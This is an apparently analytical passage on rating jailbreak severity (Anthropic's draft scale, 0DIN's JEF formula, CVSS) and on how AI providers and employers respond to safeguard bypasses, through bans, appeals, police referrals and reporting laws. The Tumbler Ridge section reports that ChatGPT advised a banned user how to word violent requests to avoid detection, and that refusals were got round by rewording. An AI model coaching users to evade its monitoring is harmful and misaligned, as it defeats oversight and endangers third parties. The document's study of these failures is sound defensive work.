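This separates a flaw's permanent features from its changing circumstances, while Anthropic's scale combines them. Whether a prompt works for ten kinds of attack depends on the jailbreak and the model, but capability gain depends on competing tools, and discoverability depends on who knows the technique. If a jailbreak's CJS level fell from 3 to 1, a reader couldn't tell from the level alone whether the jailbreak had weakened or competing tools had become as capable.

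Anthropic's scale doesn't account for the bank's circumstances. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot and jailbreaking an agent that controls live systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is identical. A jailbreak might yield some bad advice if the bank's assistant can only write text, but the same prompt could lead to fraud or an outage if the assistant can change the payment system. A provider can't include these differences in one public rating because its customers use the model in so many ways. CVSS lets each organisation adjust the score for its own situation, though Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with software flaws.

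People have also mistaken CVSS severity scores for a measure of urgency. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Attackers ignore many severe flaws and exploit some that look moderate. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision framework called SSVC. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

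Anthropic's draft has no separate entry for whether a jailbreak is known to be in use. Ease of weaponization and discoverability indicate whether attackers could use a jailbreak soon, but not whether anyone is doing so. Anthropic has said that active use in a devastating attack on a power grid or banking system would help put a jailbreak in the most severe class, so it considers evidence of active use relevant. A separate entry would make this easier to see.

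### Why adding the scores is difficult

A reasonable mathematical argument supports adding the CJS scores. If each extra point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two extra points make it nine times as dangerous, and three make it 27 times as dangerous. Adding points therefore multiplies risks, which suits a scale where each level is several times more serious than the last. The rule about zero capability gain also fits, because a risk multiplied by zero is zero.

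But this works only if a point represents the same increase in danger on every axis. Nobody has shown that moving from a secret technique to a slightly less secret one increases the danger as much as moving from help for novices to help for experts. The factor of three in the example is invented, and Anthropic describes its own scale only as "logarithmic in spirit".

The problem is easier to see in a scale with a published formula. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates its JEF score from 0 to 10, as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains:

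JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, BM is the share of tested models affected, and RT is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. FD measures how dangerous the outputs are. All four range from 0 to 1.

A hypothetical jailbreak that works on every vendor, model and subject, but whose outputs score only 0.2 for danger, gets 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.06), or 7.6. A second one that affects one vendor in five, one model in 31 and one subject in five, but whose outputs score 1 for danger, gets about 4.1. Even if the second could help someone shut down a hospital, a security team that followed the scores would start with the first.

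Anthropic's power to raise a level is meant to catch cases like the second one. CVSS version 4 instead sorts combinations of characteristics into levels. In one set, described in CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, a threat to human safety in other connected systems is enough to put a flaw in the top level. A jailbreak scale could use similar rules. For example, any technique that gave reliable expert help with an attack on a power grid could rate at least CJS-3, even if it were hard to find. Assessors would then have less arithmetic to argue about, but they would still have to agree on what counts as reliable expert help.

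### Who sets the baseline

Measuring capability gain requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Anthropic mentions scanners, public tools for exploiting flaws, and weaker AI models as baselines. Its draft doesn't specify whether comparisons with other companies' models should use their normal behavior or only their behavior when jailbroken.

This matters for jailbreaks like "Inception" that work on several companies' services. If each company could count its competitors' jailbroken models as existing tools, each could truthfully report that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing, and all of them would rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The comparison should therefore include only help that attackers can get without the jailbreak being assessed. Anthropic's tests in June seem to meet this condition, since the company said other public models had found the flaws without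 any bypass.

0DIN's formula, JEF, treats shared flaws in the opposite way, giving a jailbreak a higher score if it affects more vendors, because more products need fixing. CJS is better for judging how much one company's failure adds to the danger, while JEF is better for deciding which technique the industry as a whole should fix first.

A baseline that moves with the market can also let danger grow through a series of small steps, because each company measures only the risk that its own model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), discussing limits on what models should be able to do, calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents risk creep but can hold back a careful company while its competitors release models with weaker safeguards.

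The same could happen with jailbreak ratings. As freely available models improve, more of what a jailbroken Fable can do will count as no gain, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. Measuring the gain over current tools is a sensible way to decide how urgently Anthropic should fix a particular jailbreak, but a poor way to decide whether hospitals and banks need better defences. Assessors could also report the gain over a fixed reference, such as the tools available at the start of 2026.

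### Companies rating their own flaws

A provider has a commercial reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models as less severe, especially when a high rating could take its best product off the market. It also has the best access to the evidence. Anthropic could run the Amazon technique against many versions of its model and search recent traffic for other uses, which Moussouris could not do by reading a report.

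Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors write that even with this standing, testers find companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level helps a little, because executives can't mark down an inconvenient result. But a company that wanted a low rating could still give capability gain a low score to begin with. Publishing the four scores with the reasons for each would be more useful, because outsiders could then challenge individual scores.

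Governments are biased too, because officials will take the blame if they ignore a dangerous jailbreak, while customers and the provider bear most of the harm if officials overreact. Amazon also had a stake, since it sells access to Anthropic's models and was helping to draft the scale. An independent assessor would need to be able to reproduce the jailbreak without permission from the company or the government.

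Resilient Cyber recommends that an outside body maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws that also covers problems such as tampering with training data and is now at version 0.8. The author is a founding member of AIVSS, so this isn't a disinterested recommendation. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders. Still, a shared body would make it harder for any one company to define its own flaws as minor.

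### Harms that the scale misses

The CJS scale covers cyberattacks, and parts of it would not transfer well to other harms. In biology, an assessor could still consider how much a jailbreak helps an expert. Ease of weaponization would transfer less well, because Anthropic defines it mainly by skill with language models. Someone who obtains instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory experience, so an assessor who considered only the prompting skill required could badly overestimate how close that person was to an attack.

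The scale would also miss harm in cases where nobody gains a capability. Mindgard got violent pictures from ChatGPT, but an attacker could find or make similar ones elsewhere, so the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm using public information would also be rated CJS-0. The danger in that case is to the user, and it depends on the user's state of mind and how the chatbot responds.

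CNAS's axes apply to more subjects, but its category for unlocked content also puts already available capabilities at the low end. For harms like these, a scale would need to measure how badly the output itself can hurt someone and how likely it is to reach a vulnerable person. An uplift score of zero should end the assessment only when the safeguard exists to prevent uplift.

### Proposals since July

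Anthropic asked for criticism of its scale, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company also wanted a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which seem very similar to three of Anthropic's axes. OpenAI and Google helped found the Forum, so its proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft. But a proposal doesn't commit either company to rating its jailbreaks this way or publishing the results.

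FAR.AI instead measures the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. In July, it tested four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price is easier to understand than a sum of four scores, and it allows comparisons between companies. But it can't replace a severity rating, because a cheap jailbreak of a weak model may do less harm than an expensive jailbreak of a strong one.

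*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have the government rate the models themselves. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The proposal is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

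Such levels would help officials judge what a failed safeguard could release, though they would not measure how severe a particular jailbreak is. If the government had already assessed the model underneath Fable 5, officials would have known by June 12 how much capability its safeguards were blocking. They would still have needed to find out whether "fix this code" could unlock that capability.

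## How organisations respond to attempts

A severity rating helps a provider decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, but not what to do about the person who used it. The provider can warn that person, close the account or call the police. An employer can withdraw access or start disciplinary proceedings. Both usually have to decide without knowing what the person intended.

### From a flag to an appeal

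If someone asks ChatGPT for help with hurting a former colleague, is refused, and spends the evening rewording the request, OpenAI's automated systems may flag the conversation at any point. According to OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety, these systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. They analyse how users behave as well as what they write.

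A single message often provides too little information to identify misuse, so OpenAI also looks for patterns across a long conversation or several separate ones. According to Anthropic's undated *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company tracks violations by users and customers, and its systems act automatically or trigger a review when an account crosses certain thresholds.

Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers, whose own software connects to Claude, on thresholds for the entire account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If the bank runs its assistant through one such account, a few employees could trigger a warning for the whole bank. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects even members whose own accounts are in good standing.

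At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer investigation if the user might commit violence. Anthropic uses human reviewers to audit its automated systems and decide borderline cases, which suggests that software handles many of the clear ones alone.

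How much a reviewer can read depends partly on the customer's contract. As of August 2025, Google could log a cloud customer's prompts for up to 30 days after a classifier detected suspicious activity, but it exempted customers who paid by invoice, and others could apply to opt out. Customers whose prompts aren't logged have more privacy, but reviewers have less evidence to clear them if a flag is mistaken.

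A user who loses an account can appeal. Anthropic asks users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and has warned that replies are slower than normal. OpenAI also reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. When an organisation is on hold, an employee can ask Anthropic for a review, though the organisation would probably want one person to handle this.

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

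The three providers have similar options, which range from a warning to a report to the authorities:

| Response | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, for cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or question | Warns the user | Warns the user or blocks the answer | May ask the customer to explain |
| Partial restriction | Slows or limits access | Limits access, or stops a chat from being shared | None listed |
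| Loss of access | Suspends or terminates it | Closes the account, and may close the user's other accounts | Suspends or terminates it if abuse is severe, recurs or goes unaddressed |
| Outside report | Child abuse, and other violations it finds sufficiently concerning | Child abuse, and imminent and credible threats to others | None listed |

Providers don't have to work through these steps in order. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations, according to *Transparency and content moderation*. It typically warns individual users or blocks the answer. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, it bans them only for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. But OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to help commit violence. It also bans accounts that seek sexual material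 about children, even if they present the request as fiction, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It banned 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The totals are a poor measure of jailbreaking, because they include bans for using Claude from unsupported countries and for other breaches of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for attempts to bypass safeguards, or explain why bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026.

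In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, about 4%. Users appealed a little over 3% of bans in both periods, so the higher success rate may mean that more of the recent bans were mistakes, or that Anthropic has become more willing to admit mistakes.

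The 42,000 successful appeals are a minimum count of mistaken bans, since some wrongly banned users never appeal. Applying the 11% to all 11.4 million would be wrong, because people who create accounts in bulk for spam have little reason to appeal.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no comparable totals for bans, appeals or reports to police about violence. It lists government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 146 for account content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's policy on such requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure in response to valid legal process or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

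Providers also report suspected child abuse on their own initiative. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in those six months, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which identifies known material and leaves little room for misunderstanding. No comparable method exists for violent talk, so a reviewer who reads about a planned shooting has to judge whether it is a threat, a story or an expression of despair.

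### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would meet its threshold for a police referral.

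About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that OpenAI's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) noted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court had tested the allegations. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it would keep working with governments and police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the claims should be heard in British Columbia.

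The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released the attacker's name.

In September, Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones* published the first report on what the two accounts contained. He reported that the attacker had used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT explained why the earlier content had been flagged and suggested how to present violent requests to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused later requests, but the attacker got around the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly.

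The Canadian Press (2026) noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* that the article does not describe its sources. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken with several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

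If Follman's report is accurate, the safeguards failed in two ways. The model gave a user advice on avoiding detection. The monitoring system also either missed a banned user who was repeatedly rewording requests about violence, or flagged the account but nobody stopped the user. A lower threshold for calling the police would not have fixed either problem, because reviewers can only refer cases that reach them.

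### What OpenAI and Canada changed

O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for police referrals several months earlier, before the attack, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to find a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to police.

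The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. If the new criteria covered Van Rootselaar's account when they took effect, reviewing recent bans for violence might have led to a referral before the shooting. A provider that lowers its threshold should recheck at least its most serious old cases.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, help from local services for distressed users, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automated flags. The last two measures would best address the second account. OpenAI still requires a credible and imminent risk before it calls the police, but it now interprets this requirement more flexibly.

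The Canadian government's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would regulate large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, but it has not yet passed. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would take up amendments in the new year.

The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available. This could help people who state their intentions openly, but the provider would still need a way to recognise a real plan presented as a story.

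Under the chatbot duties in Canada's Bill C-34, each company would submit a safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. The plan would describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and give the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. The duties do not include a general duty to report dangerous users to the police, but the Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

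The public version of each plan would omit the circumstances of notifications and anything else about them that could harm a criminal investigation, but it could still reveal more than OpenAI publishes now. To judge whether a company's threshold was right, the Commission would also need to know how many of the people the company reported had turned out to be dangerous, and only the police could provide that number.

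In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. For police reports, much would depend on guidelines that the Commission can't issue until it is set up.

### Whether to call the police sooner

One argument for a lower threshold is that police may know things a provider doesn't. A violent remark without a target or date may seem vague to someone who can read only the chat, but it would look different to an officer who knew about earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house. A ban also leaves the user free to carry on elsewhere, where the provider may no longer see what they write.

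British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible but unproven. The police would have received the information about eight months before the attack, and would have needed legal grounds to do more than talk to the user. But even a modest chance of preventing a massacre can justify some mistaken police visits, so the case for a lower threshold doesn't depend on whether this call would have worked.

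The number of mistaken referrals would depend on how rare real attackers are. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and very few are planning to kill anyone. As with refusals, if the threshold were low, even careful reviewers would refer many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Some of the harmless people would be writing fiction, and others would be angry or in despair.

A mistaken referral to the police can do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. It could bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or leave an innocent person with a police record. Too many weak reports could also cause a serious one to be missed. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it, and so never receive the crisis line number it would have given them.

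An article in the *Epoch Times* raises a related objection to the Canadian bill, arguing that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to protect themselves in ways that harm their users. A company that fears a fine for failing to report but faces no penalty for a mistaken report will probably report too much. The government excluded private messages from the bill to protect privacy, but many people treat conversations with a chatbot as equally private.

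Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect. The protection against unreasonable search applies to intrusions by the state. A company decides for itself whether to call the police, but the more closely official guidelines dictate that decision, the more easily a user could argue that the company was searching conversations on the government's behalf.

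OpenAI's old threshold seems too strict if it required evidence of a target, means and timing, because few people would tell a chatbot all three. Several weaker signs together can be enough. By Follman's account, the attacker's two ChatGPT accounts contained violent fantasies about mass killings, uploaded images of deadly violence and talk of becoming notorious. The attacker also used the second account to evade a ban and repeatedly got around refusals. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but a trained reviewer who saw all five would have good reason to call the police.

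A jailbreak attempt shouldn't lead to a referral by itself, since it shows only that the user wanted an answer the system withheld. An attempt matters more when the user is already discussing violence against real people, because disguising the request then suggests that the user is trying to avoid attention.

### Staff who bypass safeguards

Employers have to decide whether an employee's jailbreak attempt broke a rule, though rarely whether to call the police. Many workplaces had computer policies long before they had chatbots. A widely used template from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, forbids staff to circumvent user authentication or the security of any host, network or account. Talking a chatbot out of a refusal doesn't clearly fall under that rule. An employer that wants to forbid it should say so and explain that asking again in clearer words is acceptable.

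The provider's rules also apply to employees, and the employer can break them too. Anthropic forbids giving access to anyone it has banned. On a literal reading, the bank could break this rule by letting an employee use its assistant after Anthropic had banned that employee's private Claude account. The bank would normally have no way to know about the ban, so enforcing the rule before telling the bank would be harsh.

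Providers can avoid punishing a whole company for one employee's actions if they can tell its users apart. The developer documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic describes an optional identifier that a deployer can attach to each request, without which the provider can't tell which user sent it. Both recommend a code, such as a hashed username, that doesn't reveal the person's name. The provider can then report that one user keeps triggering safeguards, and the deployer can look up who it is.

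Standards for managing AI call for organisations to keep records but let them decide how much. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an organisation decides when its AI systems should record events, but they must do so at least while in use. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring after deployment, including plans for responding to incidents and ways for users to give feedback and appeal, but like ISO/IEC 42001, it does not require employers to read every employee's prompts.

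Data protection law limits what an employer may do with those records. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office told employers in 2023 that they must have a lawful reason for monitoring, tell workers what they monitor and why, and choose the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose. They must also assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to seriously affect workers' rights.

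A company that skips these steps may not be able to rely on what it finds. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him for using a work account for private conversations. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be.

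Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to rate people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, or to track their communications without consent. A bank that secretly had Claude read its refusal logs and rank employees by how suspicious they seemed would therefore break the policy, whatever its staff had done.

### An illustrative rule for an employer

The following rule is illustrative, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard. It assumes that the employer has told staff what it logs and has a list of people allowed to test the assistant.

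| What the log shows | Who looks at it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A single refusal | Nobody looks at it by name; the product team sees totals | None |
| Several refusals of the same plainly worded task | The product team | Ask what the employee needs, then change the model or apply for verified access |
| Repeated attempts to disguise the same request | A trained reviewer, who reads the whole sequence | Ask for an explanation; warn the employee if there is no good one |
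| A successful bypass with a harmless answer | The reviewer and the security team | Report the flaw to the provider and remind the employee of the rule |
| A successful bypass with a dangerous answer | The security team, the manager and a lawyer | Suspend access, keep the records, and find out why the employee wanted the answer and where it went |

A credible threat to someone's life would override the table at any stage, and the employer should call the emergency services.

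Under this rule, the bank programmer's cyber refusal leads to no follow-up. If the same code causes refusals all week, someone offers help. If the programmer then falsely claims to own another company's system and tries four different cover stories, a reviewer would ask about it. The reviewer would ask even if every attempt failed, because failure shows only that the safeguard worked and isn't evidence that the programmer's purpose was harmless.

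The fourth row is deliberately lenient because the bank needs to know about flaws, and an employee who stumbles on a bypass is more likely to report it if the report doesn't lead to punishment. Someone could abuse this by experimenting until a bypass worked and then reporting it as an accident, but the earlier attempts would be in the log. For the last row, a severity scale can help the security team judge the flaw, but the penalty should depend on the employee's explanation and what happened to the answer.

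The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because true and invented context can read almost alike. The reviewer should therefore ask the manager about the employee's assignments before confronting anyone.

### What providers must report by law

The main laws on advanced AI generally require a provider to file a report only after serious harm, or when a particular kind of failure shows that catastrophe has become more likely. None of them requires providers to report every jailbreak.

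| Rules | Deadline for a first report | When a jailbreak would count |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | It leads, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | It leads to catastrophic harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

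The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its incident rules apply to the most capable models. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

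California's law, which took effect in January 2026, uses a narrower list of "critical safety incidents". Most involve stolen models or models that escape their developers' control. A user's jailbreak would mainly count if it led to harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

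The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model if they clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. This could have included a dangerous jailbreak that nobody had yet exploited. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

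These rules would not have required a report of the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, since it harmed nobody. California's law also would not treat a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge as a catastrophe. Eight people died and, according to Van Dort, 27 others were injured, which is below the threshold, and a chatbot's conversation about guns is not the kind of help the law describes. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only to incidents already on the list. Under the EU code, a provider could have to report a similar attack in Europe within ten days if it had reason to think its model had contributed to the deaths.

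All these duties concern what a model did and require a report to a regulator. They don't cover when a provider should warn the police about a person who has not yet hurt anyone. A dangerous jailbreak may also go unreported if a tester finds it before an attacker does, even though regulators could learn a lot from it. CNAS's proposal for a central place to report jailbreaks would therefore be a useful addition to the laws.

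### What a ban can't stop

A banned user may open another account. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's, and OpenAI tries to detect them, but Tumbler Ridge shows how this detection can fail. Stricter identity checks would make returning harder, but they would also require millions of harmless users to hand over documents, and banned users could still borrow or steal accounts.

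A ban can also come too late. OpenAI banned the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters in February, but the campaign against Japan's prime minister had apparently already gone ahead. OpenAI described the wider effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), so losing one account probably did little to slow it.

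Resold access makes it harder to ban the right person. A reseller can pass requests from many customers through its own accounts, and the provider sees only those accounts. If the provider closes one, the reseller can move its customers to another. If the reseller uses stolen credentials, as Microsoft alleges Storm-2139 did, a ban may cut off the victim of the theft while the attackers switch to other stolen credentials. Anthropic's policy forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, but the people who run such services already ignore it.

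Providers can detect more resellers by looking for traffic that no single customer would produce, such as requests in many languages at all hours about unrelated targets. They can also share what they find with each other. Anthropic says it passes information to other AI companies in sufficiently serious cases, which may stop a banned reseller from switching suppliers. But if the first ban was a mistake, sharing could lead other companies to ban the same innocent user, and those bans might remain even after a successful appeal to the first company.

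Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no provider sees the prompts or has an account to close. Users can remove the model's safety training or pick a version from which someone else has already removed it. Employers can still control which models run on their own computers. Elsewhere, the remaining defences are outside the AI system: software that companies have already patched, banks that spot unusual transfers, and relatives or teachers who notice that someone is in trouble.
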